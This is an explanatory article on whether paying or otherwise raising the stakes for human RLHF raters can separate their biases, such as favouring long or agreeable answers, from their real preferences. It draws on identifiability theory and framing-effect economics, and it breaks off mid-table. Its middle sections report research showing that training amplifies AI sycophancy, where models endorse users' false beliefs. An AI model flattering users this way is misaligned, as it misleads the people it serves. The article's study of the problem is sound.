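# Does raising the stakes for human raters separate their biases from their real preferences?

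## What a human rating records, and what "higher stakes" can mean

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, most of them paid, compare a system's responses and record which is better. Further training then makes the system more likely to produce responses like the ones the raters chose. But raters skim, get tired and are swayed by polished writing, so their judgments reflect both what they care about and their mistakes about whether a response has it.

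One proposal for separating raters' biases from their real preferences is to collect the same judgments twice, once when little depends on them and once when a lot does. If raters make smaller errors when they have more reason to be careful, but their values stay the same, the difference between the two sets should show which parts of the ratings were bias and which were preference. Whether this can work depends on what a rating records and on what increases when the stakes rise.

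### From comparisons to a trained AI

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on curated examples of good responses. Next, raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a separate *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, developers adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

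Each data point is a *pairwise comparison*, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark showing which response the rater chose. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how the reward model is trained to minimise a loss that is small when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one and large when it does the reverse. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one point. After many thousands of such corrections, the reward model can score responses that no human has read, and its scores then steer the language model's training without a rater.

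Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(value of A − value of B)))

where β, the *sensitivity*, is how reliably a rater picks the response that scores higher in their own eyes. Take a rater for whom response A is worth 3 and response B is worth 2. With β = 1 the rater picks A 73% of the time. With β = 3 that rises to 95%, and with β = 0.2 it drops to 55%, which is hard to tell from tossing a coin. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically fix β at a single number for all raters and all comparisons. This treats every departure from a rater's values as random slippage of the same size everywhere. It leaves no room for errors that lean one way.

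### Value, bias and noise

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives the number of days in a sentence. The other is 250 words long and adds advice on cooling, containers and reheating. A rater picks the longer answer.

A rater may choose the longer of two answers for different reasons, but the recorded rating is the same. The rater may want the extra detail and would still want it after checking every line. That is a *value*, or real preference: what a rater would want counted in the judgment after careful and informed thought. The rater may instead have assumed that the longer answer was better because of its length. That is a *bias*, a systematic influence on judgments, in a consistent direction, that does not reflect the rater's values. Or the rater may have been distracted and picked an answer arbitrarily. That is *noise*, variation with no consistent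 direction, which averages out over many judgments of the same item.

Random noise is the smallest problem with human ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that independent errors fade as labels accumulate, but averaging doesn't remove a shift that pushes many judgments the same way. A thousand raters clicking at random would split about evenly between the two rice answers. A thousand raters who mistake length for quality would overwhelmingly choose the long answer, and so would a thousand who like detail.

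The definition of value above is a working one that not everybody would accept. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological work according to which people may form a preference while answering the question, in which case there was no earlier preference to recover. In the paper's own study, changing what human labelers believed an AI agent could do also changed their preferences between its actions.

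A comparison records which response won but not why, and Hahm and colleagues designed an experiment around this. They trained a model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then took the place of human raters and ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favour the word itself, and between responses of similar content it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the "AI" responses kept winning because they were better, and after training on the results, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Human raters who followed the same protocol produced data with the same skew. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, and there is a formal proof that choices alone are not enough to distinguish a bias from a value.

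### What raters are known to favour

Length is the best-studied case. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare pieces of AI-written legal work generated at different levels of quality. The better piece was nearly always longer too, so in a follow-up, twelve of the attorneys compared 300 of the pairs again, with the weaker piece regenerated to be longer than the better one. The rate at which they preferred the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues stop short of calling this length bias, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the attorneys may have been rewarding that.

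The difference in length between preferred and rejected answers varies. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even where they were no safer.

People also like an AI that agrees with them, a trait researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue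 with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say the AI they chose gave the most useful advice. Their choice could reflect a bias, or they could have knowingly picked the AI that made them feel understood.

The evidence on confident tone is thinner. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging an AI's wrong statements cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, as intended. When the system placed its own hedges, it sometimes hedged correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, though the effects of these self-placed hedges were not statistically significant. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human persuaders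 used hedging words roughly 40% more often than AI persuaders, and suggests that listeners may place too much trust in an emphatic style.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots. All three explanations are possible in its dataset. Longer and more confident answers may win at similar quality, and this effect is hard to separate from what users really prefer. Some users may also vote without reading both answers carefully.

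### Why training can enlarge a small tilt

Part of the enlargement happens in the reward model, which can favor a feature more than the people whose choices it imitates. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at a sample of the comparisons behind several widely used reward models. Where only one of two responses used list formatting, human raters had picked it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then built pairs that differed mainly in one surface feature (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) and showed them to people and to reward models. The features correlated slightly negatively with the human choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36). On sycophancy the people split about evenly, which weighs somewhat against the studies above.

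The rest happens when developers train the AI against the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(k × reward) and rescales, where k is the strength of the training. In an invented example, an AI endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores endorsement one point above correction. Even if nobody's opinion of flattery changes, training raises the share of endorsements to 40% at k = 1 and 83% at k = 3.

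Shapira and colleagues trace the one-point gap back to the raters. If the standard choice formula holds, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when raters favour agreement over correction, averaged over pairs on the log-odds scale. They also measured the gap in public reward models, using prompts that push back on a right answer or suggest a wrong one. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on about 30–40% of these prompts. When they sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the AI agreed more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, so this selection strengthens a tilt towards truth as well as a tilt towards agreement.

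### The case for raising the stakes

Reading two long answers and checking their claims takes effort, so a rater may judge by length instead. This shortcut is reasonable, since thorough answers do tend to be longer. Horter and colleagues describe cognitive biases as shortcuts that give up some accuracy for speed and that show up more under conditions such as time pressure. A rater who is paid the same whichever answer they choose gains nothing by checking. If careless judgments are penalized heavily enough, checking becomes worth the effort, and the rater should stop using the shortcut. But a rater who prefers detail has no such reason to change when the stakes rise, because that preference doesn't save effort and dropping it gains them nothing.

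Across many pairs like the rice answers, raters might pick the longer response 70% of the time at low stakes. Under the proposal, this preference counts as a value if the figure stays the same at high stakes. If it drops to 55%, the 15-point difference counts as bias. At high stakes, raters who had been clicking at random would also start to give the same verdict when they saw the same pair again.

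Comparing ratings at two levels of stakes is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β when a bias seems likely, so the model must already be able to recognize biases. With two levels of stakes, the raters' own behaviour would separate biases from preferences, even on questions of taste that have no answer key. But this rests on the empirical assumptions that biases come from saving effort, that higher stakes make raters more careful, and that raters' values stay the same at both levels.

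### Four kinds of stakes

Stakes are whatever depends on a judgment, and for a rater that can be at least four different things.

*Accuracy pay* is money a rater earns for giving the answer scored as correct, so someone has to decide which answer that is. For example, a rater might get an extra dollar each time their choice between the two rice answers matches the verdict of a panel of food scientists.

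With *personal consequence*, the rater receives or lives with the option they choose. For example, a rater picks between two meal plans and then eats from the chosen one for a week. This needs no answer key because the rater bears the results of a bad choice, but it works only if they can tell by the end of the week that the choice was bad.

*Accountability* means that the rater expects to be watched or to have to justify the judgment. For example, a supervisor might announce that she will pick ten of today's comparisons and ask for the reasons behind them. The rater then has a reason to make choices that will sound right to the supervisor, even if no money is involved.

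The *size of the outcome* is how much good or harm depends on the thing being judged, whoever bears it. It is larger for two answers about a child's high fever than for two limericks, even if the rater earns the same for both, works unobserved and has no children. Increasing it usually means changing the question as well.

The importance of an outcome and the rater's financial incentive to judge it accurately can easily vary separately. The clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* concern large outcomes, but that alone doesn't mean raters are paid for accuracy. A quiz with a cash prize pays for accuracy even though little else depends on the answers.

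### How raters work today

Companies mostly buy ratings by the hour or by the task. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median advertised rate for AI training work at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. *What is an AI Trainer?*, a guide from Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, gives $12–25 for simple labelling and checking, $25–50 for work that needs more judgment, and $60–100 or more for specialists. The Nation (2025) reported a starting wage of $16 for generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements for attorneys at that rate. Much of the variation has little to do with the work. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering $300 and another $24.

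None of this pay depends on accuracy. The attorney's $400 and the generalist's $16 stay the same whichever response they choose. A high wage does add accountability, because the rater has more to lose if someone finds the work careless, but how much it adds depends on how the work is checked.

The checking is patchy. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a copywriter who had to install monitoring software before starting for Mercor, and whose work went on to reviewers further down the line. Research teams publish more detail than companies do:

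- *SimulatorArena* (2025) admitted only workers with a 98% approval record, screened each batch with GPT-4o and then by eye, and barred those whose work fell short, about 6% of the total. It paid by the task, at around $20 an hour.
- *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid $12 an hour and used four test items on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed, a version of what the trade calls golden questions.
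- *StoryAlign* (2026) reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of annotations.
- *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gave each item to three annotators and sent disagreements to review.

Less is public about the large developers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered workers on agreement or other direct measures of label quality, and in later documents the company mainly says that it works through data platforms. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints, and both give workers good reason to take shortcuts.

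These checks catch raters who click at random, but they are much weaker against a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about quality control based on agreement between raters. If three annotators all mistake length for quality, they will agree with one another, and the item will never be reviewed.

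## Why choices alone cannot tell a bias from a value

More ratings do not remove a bias that raters share. Seeing more of each rater would not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an observer who saw what a person chose in every situation they might ever meet could not tell from the choices alone which ones were mistakes.

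### Any behaviour fits any set of values

The proof splits a person into two parts. The *reward* R represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The *planner* p is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and forgetfulness. Applying the planner to the reward gives a *policy* π, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The observer has to infer R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation could add nothing.

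Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every R.

A rater who always picks the longer answer may therefore want detail and choose well, or may want brevity but have a length bias strong enough to determine every choice. Both accounts predict the same choice every time. The same is true if the rater picks the longer answer only 70% of the time, because the planner can also produce that rate.

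This matters when an AI acts on its guess about the person's reward, R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as *regret*, the gap between what the AI achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. The person's behaviour rules out no reward, so whatever the AI does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

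A planner that ignores what the person wants looks like a cheat. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points too, and scientists get by because they prefer the simple ones. Most of the paper deals with this reply. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that the silly explanations are among the shortest. Three of them fit any policy:

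| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Cares about nothing and clicks mechanically |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wanted every choice |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly irrational and hated every choice |

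Running a planner on its reward reproduces π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than π itself. Each pair in the table is π plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. A believable pair has to specify more about the person, such as how strong each bias is and why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the believable pair is longer than the silly ones.

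They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes a chosen program short. A critic might add that the reasoning proves too much, since it would also seem to stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe. But physicists, too, may rely on something besides brevity.

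Another pair creates a problem that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Take the believable pair (p, R) and reverse every value in R to get −R. Define a planner −p that flips the sign of any reward it receives before passing it to p. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Two sign changes add almost nothing to a program's length, so an account in which the rater wants the exact opposite of what they really want, and always fails to get it, is about as simple as the truth.

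Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but similar tricks defeat both changes.

### Recording the stakes does not escape the theorem

The theorem still applies when we compare low and high stakes, because a "situation" can contain anything, even the person's whole history, so it can include the stakes. Each situation s becomes two, (s, low) and (s, high), and the policy covers what the rater does in both. Requiring values to stay the same at both levels doesn't help on its own. A planner may respond to stakes in any way, so for any reward that ignores the stakes, some planner still returns the observed behaviour.

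Suppose a rater picks the longer rice answer at low stakes and the shorter one at high stakes. Under the proposal, this means the rater wanted the shorter answer all along and was careless when little depended on the choice. But the rater may want the longer answer and choose the shorter one under pressure because it is easier to defend. Or they may want detail when the stakes are low and brevity when they are high, in which case both choices reflect what they want.

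In an appendix about manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a case with the same structure. Every situation includes a yes/no variable that affects only how the person behaves. They consider two planners, one always rational and one rational only when the variable is "no", and two rewards, one that ignores the variable and one that changes with it. Three of the four combinations fit the behaviour. The always-rational planner with the unchanging reward does not, because it would produce the same behaviour in both conditions.

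If a rater chooses differently at high stakes than at low stakes, that difference alone shows only that the rater's errors changed, their values changed, or both. Someone still has to assume that the high-stakes choices are closer to the rater's values. This treats stakes as a *decision-quality instrument*, a manipulation that changes how prone people are to a bias without changing what they prefer.

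### How much an added assumption can do

Economists have a version of this problem even when they assume that people are rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that choice frequencies reveal only differences in value between the available options, and that many different rewards produce the same behaviour. They cite a proof that watching someone in two environments, where the same actions lead to sufficiently different consequences, determines the reward up to a constant. This is encouraging for a design with two levels of stakes, but the proof holds only if the person is rational in both environments. Without that assumption, the planner that ignores the reward can again explain the person's choices.

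Assuming that people learn from their mistakes is generally not enough to infer how strongly they prefer one action to another, which a reward model must represent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, the agent's behaviour reveals only which action it prefers in each situation.

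In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for the weakest assumptions that would separate biases from preferences. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is already a strong assumption, because people may well have different biases in different tasks, and it still does not rule out the reversed reward. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Golden questions could provide that knowledge for raters. If a comparison has a near-certain answer and the rater is trying to find it, a wrong choice reveals something about how the rater plans.

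Shah and colleagues tested both assumptions on simulated agents with various biases moving around small grids. An AI that planned with the inferred rewards collected 89% of the available reward on average when the method had known rewards to learn from, and 86% when it began by treating the agents as optimal and then adjusted. Removing that starting point while keeping the rest of the method dropped the figure to 3%. Learning the planner also required an approximate neural network, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases increased it.

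### The same pattern in a bias and a taste

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Armstrong's post *Three anchorings* uses chocolate to show why they are needed. In a well-known experiment, people who first think of the last two digits of their social security number offer more for a box of chocolates when those digits are higher, an effect called *anchoring*. If there is no number, but one seller is polite and another is rude, Armstrong expects people to offer the rude seller less. The price would also change if one batch were delicious and the other disgusting.

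In all three cases, changing one detail changes the price. Almost everyone would call the first a bias and the third a preference, and people would argue about the rude seller, but no one could tell a bias from a preference by looking only at the prices.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. An announcer first mentions a random high or low number, and the bids move towards it. One bidder might be anchored. Another might be fully rational but enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. A third, also anchored, prefers dark chocolate, but the announcer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour", which shifts the bids so far that the bidder seems to prefer milk. By mixing biases and tastes, Armstrong constructs six different bidders who all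 bid identically.

An experimenter could let the bidders pick the number. Someone who enjoys matching it should pick a low one to get that pleasure for less money, while someone who is merely anchored would pick their own valuation or a random number. But a sufficiently contrived pleasure would explain that behaviour too. We find the test persuasive because we already assume that people want money and handle it fairly sensibly. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but he argues that an AI wouldn't learn them from watching the bids.

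He suggests taking them from the models that people have of themselves and one another. Nobody thinks buyers truly value paying a price close to their social security number, and such wide agreement suggests that people judge rationality in similar ways. An AI could start from those shared judgments. This is harder for ratings because the disputed features are more like the rude seller than the random number. Reasonable people disagree about whether wanting a chatbot to be agreeable is a mistake, and they tend not to notice their own biases.

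Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but her calculations differ, and anyone who could read them would know whether she wanted to win or lose. Similarly, the chocolate buyer might consider nuts when working out what a bar is worth, but never consider having just heard the number 87. That would be a reason to count nuts as a taste and the number as a bias. The method depends on identifying what each step of someone's thinking refers to, which is much harder in a brain than in a short program with labelled variables.

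Current methods for correcting ratings also bring in outside assumptions. Horter and colleagues use a language-model judge to reduce the weight of choices that look biased. Because the judge may get some kinds of bias consistently backwards, they check it against 20 labelled examples of each kind and reverse its verdicts where necessary. They need the labels because the raters' choices could not show which verdicts to reverse.

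### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether interfering with people reveals more than watching them. They use a *bandit* model, in which a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success rate that the user has to learn. Users update their beliefs correctly on the outcomes they perceive, but a biased user misperceives some outcomes. The observer sees which options the user picks but not the outcomes.

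A biased user might perceive real successes as successes with a fixed probability u, and real failures as successes with a fixed probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at a rate of uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time appear to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time, respectively. An unbiased user could face options whose true success rates are those apparent rates. If both users start with the same beliefs, they see the same results and make the same choices with the same probabilities, and update in the same way, however long they continue.

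No observer who sees only actions can do better than chance at telling these two users apart. In simulations, trained classifiers scored 50% even with 800 rounds of choices. The two users' actions also match at u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, where the distortion reverses the order of the options and the biased user pursues the worst one.

Biechy and colleagues then consider a confirmation bias in which users are more likely to perceive an option's failures as successes the more confident they are in it. An observer can test for this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually loses confidence and switches, while a biased user who was already confident stays. In one simulated setting, 16 consecutive forced failures were enough to classify users with 95% accuracy, far fewer than the theoretical guarantee of 260. When users remained free to switch options, classification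 took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about 10 forced failures on average.

An observer learns nothing from the same block of failures about a fixed distortion that never turns failures into successes (v = 0), because the biased user and the unbiased counterpart both perceive every forced failure correctly and keep making the same choices. If v is above zero, the biased user perceives some of the forced failures as successes and their choices stop matching, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how much an observer could learn from that. They also leave open whether watching alone could detect the confirmation bias.

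An intervention such as raising the stakes can therefore expose a bias only if the bias responds to it. Paying raters for accuracy may expose a length bias that comes from saving effort. But raters who mistake length for thoroughness even when they read carefully will favour long answers at both low and high stakes, so the comparison will misclassify their bias as a value.

The model is simpler than the problem with raters because the observer knows that all its users want successes. Only the users' perceptions and surroundings are uncertain, whereas with raters, what they want is also unknown. Biechy and colleagues add that real choices may reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals, and that real users would leave after 16 failures in a row. The model does not include effort or pay, so it cannot predict which biases in human ratings higher stakes would change.

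## What must hold for a change in stakes to separate them

Changing the stakes can separate biases from values only under assumptions about how people respond. Economists have worked out a useful set of assumptions for a similar problem, in which people's choices depend on an arbitrary detail of how the options are presented.

### Frames and consistent choosers

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers consent when they have to opt in, and 65% consent when they have to opt out to refuse. Customers control their data under both policies, so it isn't obvious how many of them want to share it.

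The default here is a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation that affects choices but not preferences. Another example is which option comes first. Goldin and Reck call people *consistent* if they would choose the same option under both frames. The company can't identify these people, because each customer faces only one policy. But four assumptions are enough to work out how many there are and what they want:

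- **Frame separability:** People's preferences do not depend on the frame. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the season changes what they want.
- **Frame exogeneity:** The people who face one frame would choose in the same way, on average, as the people who face the other. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **The consistency principle:** People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
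- **Frame monotonicity:** The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. No customer would consent under opt-in but refuse under opt-out.

Under opt-in, the default is to refuse, so the 40% who consent have gone against it and would also consent under opt-out. By the same reasoning, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. These two groups make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them (40/75) prefer to share their data. The remaining 25% follow whichever default they get, so we can't infer their preferences from their choices. Depending on what those 25% prefer, between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share. Without frame monotonicity, the range would be 5% to 100%.

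People who follow the default may not want the same things as everyone else. Goldin and Reck tested this on 9,887 employees of a US company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49% under the first policy and 86% under the second, which implies that 63% of employees would make the same choice under either policy, and that 78% of those preferred to enrol. But groups with more of these consistent employees, such as high earners, also had a stronger preference for enrolling. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimate that 71% of the employees who followed the default wanted to enrol. The estimate is 56% under a model in which people follow the default when they have little to gain from thinking.

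The same could be true of raters, so discarding the inconsistent ones may discard some values along with the errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose consistency tests for AI feedback. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those verdicts may have flipped because the removed annotators saw harm differently. Consistency tests also miss errors that a rater makes every time. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle fails in that case, and their method would count the error as a preference.

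### Decision-quality instruments

To learn what people who follow the frame want, Goldin and Reck use a decision-quality instrument, which here means something that affects only how prone people are to follow the frame. Their examples include time pressure, the cost of getting information, and having to remember a ten-digit number while choosing.

Suppose an instrument makes customers less prone to follow the default. Let r be the resulting rise in the share who consent under opt-in, and f the fall in the share who consent under opt-out. The customers who become consistent then make up r + f of the total. Goldin and Reck's formula for the share of them who prefer to consent simplifies to

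r / (r + f)

For example, if the company simplifies its privacy settings, consent might rise from 40% to 45% under opt-in and fall from 65% to 50% under opt-out. The gap between the policies would shrink from 25 points to 5, so 20% of customers would have stopped following the default. The 5-point rise under opt-in must come from customers in this group who want to share, so the formula gives 0.05/0.20, or 25%, which is much lower than the 53% among customers who were consistent from the start.

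Only 5% of customers still follow the default, and the share of all customers who prefer to share must lie between 45% and 50%. A single number requires a guess about the last 5%. In an appendix, Goldin and Reck suggest fitting a curve to the preferences of consistent choosers as their share of customers grows. Here 53% of consistent choosers prefer to share when 75% of customers are consistent, and 47% do when 95% are. A straight line through these points reaches about 46% when everyone is consistent.

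An instrument that affects few people gives an imprecise estimate. With 1,000 customers in each of the four conditions, Goldin and Reck's formula for the standard error would give the 25% estimate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. If 5% of customers had stopped following the default instead of 20%, the margin would be about four times as wide.

### Stakes as an instrument

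Higher stakes might work in the same way. In the model where people follow the default because thinking isn't worth the effort, paying them for accuracy gives them more reason to think. A developer could show raters two versions of a comparison, one with response A padded and the other with response B padded, and see whether raters choose the padded response less often at high stakes.

Goldin and Reck's method starts from a frame that everyone agrees is irrelevant. Few people would object to treating the order of two responses as a frame, but the developer is trying to find out whether length is one. For a rater who likes detail, padding may be more like the change of season, because it makes the response more attractive.

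Padding can also add useful information by accident. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model pad responses, then rewrite them without the padding, so that both versions had been rewritten. In one of their examples, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which a careful reader might want to know.

With ratings, a change in stakes therefore has to establish more than an instrument does in Goldin and Reck. It has to show whether length is a frame at all, as well as what raters would choose without its influence. Four conditions must hold for it to show both.

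**Higher stakes have to change the bias.** Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied a case where the stakes were personal consequences. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, moved some low-income members to a randomly selected drug plan unless they chose one themselves. Members who got one of the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, compared with 4.3% for those whose plans covered more of their drugs. Yet people with the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own plan than people with the best-fitting ones, an effect so small that stakes like these would be almost useless as an instrument for separating bias from preference.

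Raters may respond more strongly. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues note that people in laboratory and survey experiments do attend more closely to a decision when more depends on it, perhaps because the experiment already focuses their attention on it. Raters are in a similar position, since they have both responses in front of them and know about any bonus. But some biases barely change even when the pay is very high.

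**Values have to stay the same.** Goldin and Reck require only that the preferred option stay the same, but a reward model also learns how strongly raters prefer it, so that strength must stay the same too. They suggest testing whether the instrument, here the change in stakes, affects choices where there is no framing effect. A developer could run this test on pairs of responses with equal length and similar layout. If most raters choose A at low stakes and B at high stakes, a weaker bias towards length can't explain the switch. The raters' real preferences may have changed with the stakes.

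**Everyone's bias has to move in the same direction.** Suppose that out of 100 raters, higher stakes cause 20 to stop following the padding and make another 15 so nervous that they start following it. Five of the 20 prefer A, and so do two of the 15. The number of raters who choose A when B is padded rises by three, and the number who follow the padding falls by five. The formula gives 3/5, or 60%, as the share who prefer A, but the true share is 25% among those who stopped following the padding and 13% among those who started.

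**The stakes have to be high enough to show where the bias would end.** If the effect of length on ratings halves between low and high stakes, it might disappear or level off at still higher stakes. Any effect that remains could be a real preference for detail or a bias that money doesn't change. Testing more levels of stakes would let a developer fit a better curve, but its shape beyond the highest level would still be a guess.

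Response times could offer a way around this last problem. When two opposite frames lead different shares of people to choose an option, *Time is Knowledge* (2024) explains how response times can locate the true share who prefer it between those two, for instance if the frames distort choices symmetrically. This method works without a change in stakes but requires an agreed frame.

### Adding noise to the model

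Goldin and Reck assume that each person would make one definite choice under each frame. But raters make random slips, and they probably make fewer when the stakes are higher. The standard choice formula can represent these slips with β, the rater's sensitivity.

The formula is easiest to use in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. Log-odds are 0 when the chance of picking A is 50%, about 1.1 when it is 75%, and about 2.2 when it is 90%. With an extra term for length, the formula becomes

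log-odds of picking A = β(s)[Δv(s) + w(s)b]

Here s is the stakes, and Δv is the *value gap*, which is how much more A is worth to the rater than B, leaving length aside. b is the pull of length, which is positive when A is the longer response and negative when B is. The weight w determines how much that pull affects the rater.

Researchers already use models like this at a single level of stakes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted one to about 127,000 votes from the French government's chatbot comparison site. One standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for formatting, vocabulary and which AI wrote each response. For bold text the figure was 11.0%. Arena.ai, a similar site, has corrected its rankings for length and formatting by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

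These corrections estimate the product of β, w and b, and they can't show whether the effect is a bias. The full correction by Zilinskas and colleagues moved 36 of 116 AI models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better.

Because β multiplies everything else, noisier choices look the same as smaller differences in value. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every gap, so simulated raters' accuracy on a pair falls from 90% to 75%. For this reason, Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that coefficients from two data sets are not directly comparable, and the same problem arises when comparing ratings at low and high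 stakes.

### How a smaller bias can look unchanged

Suppose B is somewhat better than A apart from length, with Δv = −0.4. One version of the comparison pads A, so b = 1, and the other pads B, so b = −1.

At low stakes, let β = 1 and w = 1. When A has the padding, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, so raters choose A 64.6% of the time. When B has the padding, the log-odds are −0.4 − 1 = −1.4, so raters choose A 19.8% of the time.

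Suppose that at high stakes raters become twice as sensitive and give length half as much weight, so β = 2 and w = 0.5. The log-odds are 2 × (−0.4 + 0.5) = 0.2 when A has the padding and 2 × (−0.4 − 0.5) = −1.8 when B does. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the effect of length and leaves β × Δv. Half their difference is the effect of length on the log-odds, β × w.

| Stakes | Raters choose A when A is padded | Raters choose A when B is padded | Average log-odds | Pull of length in log-odds |
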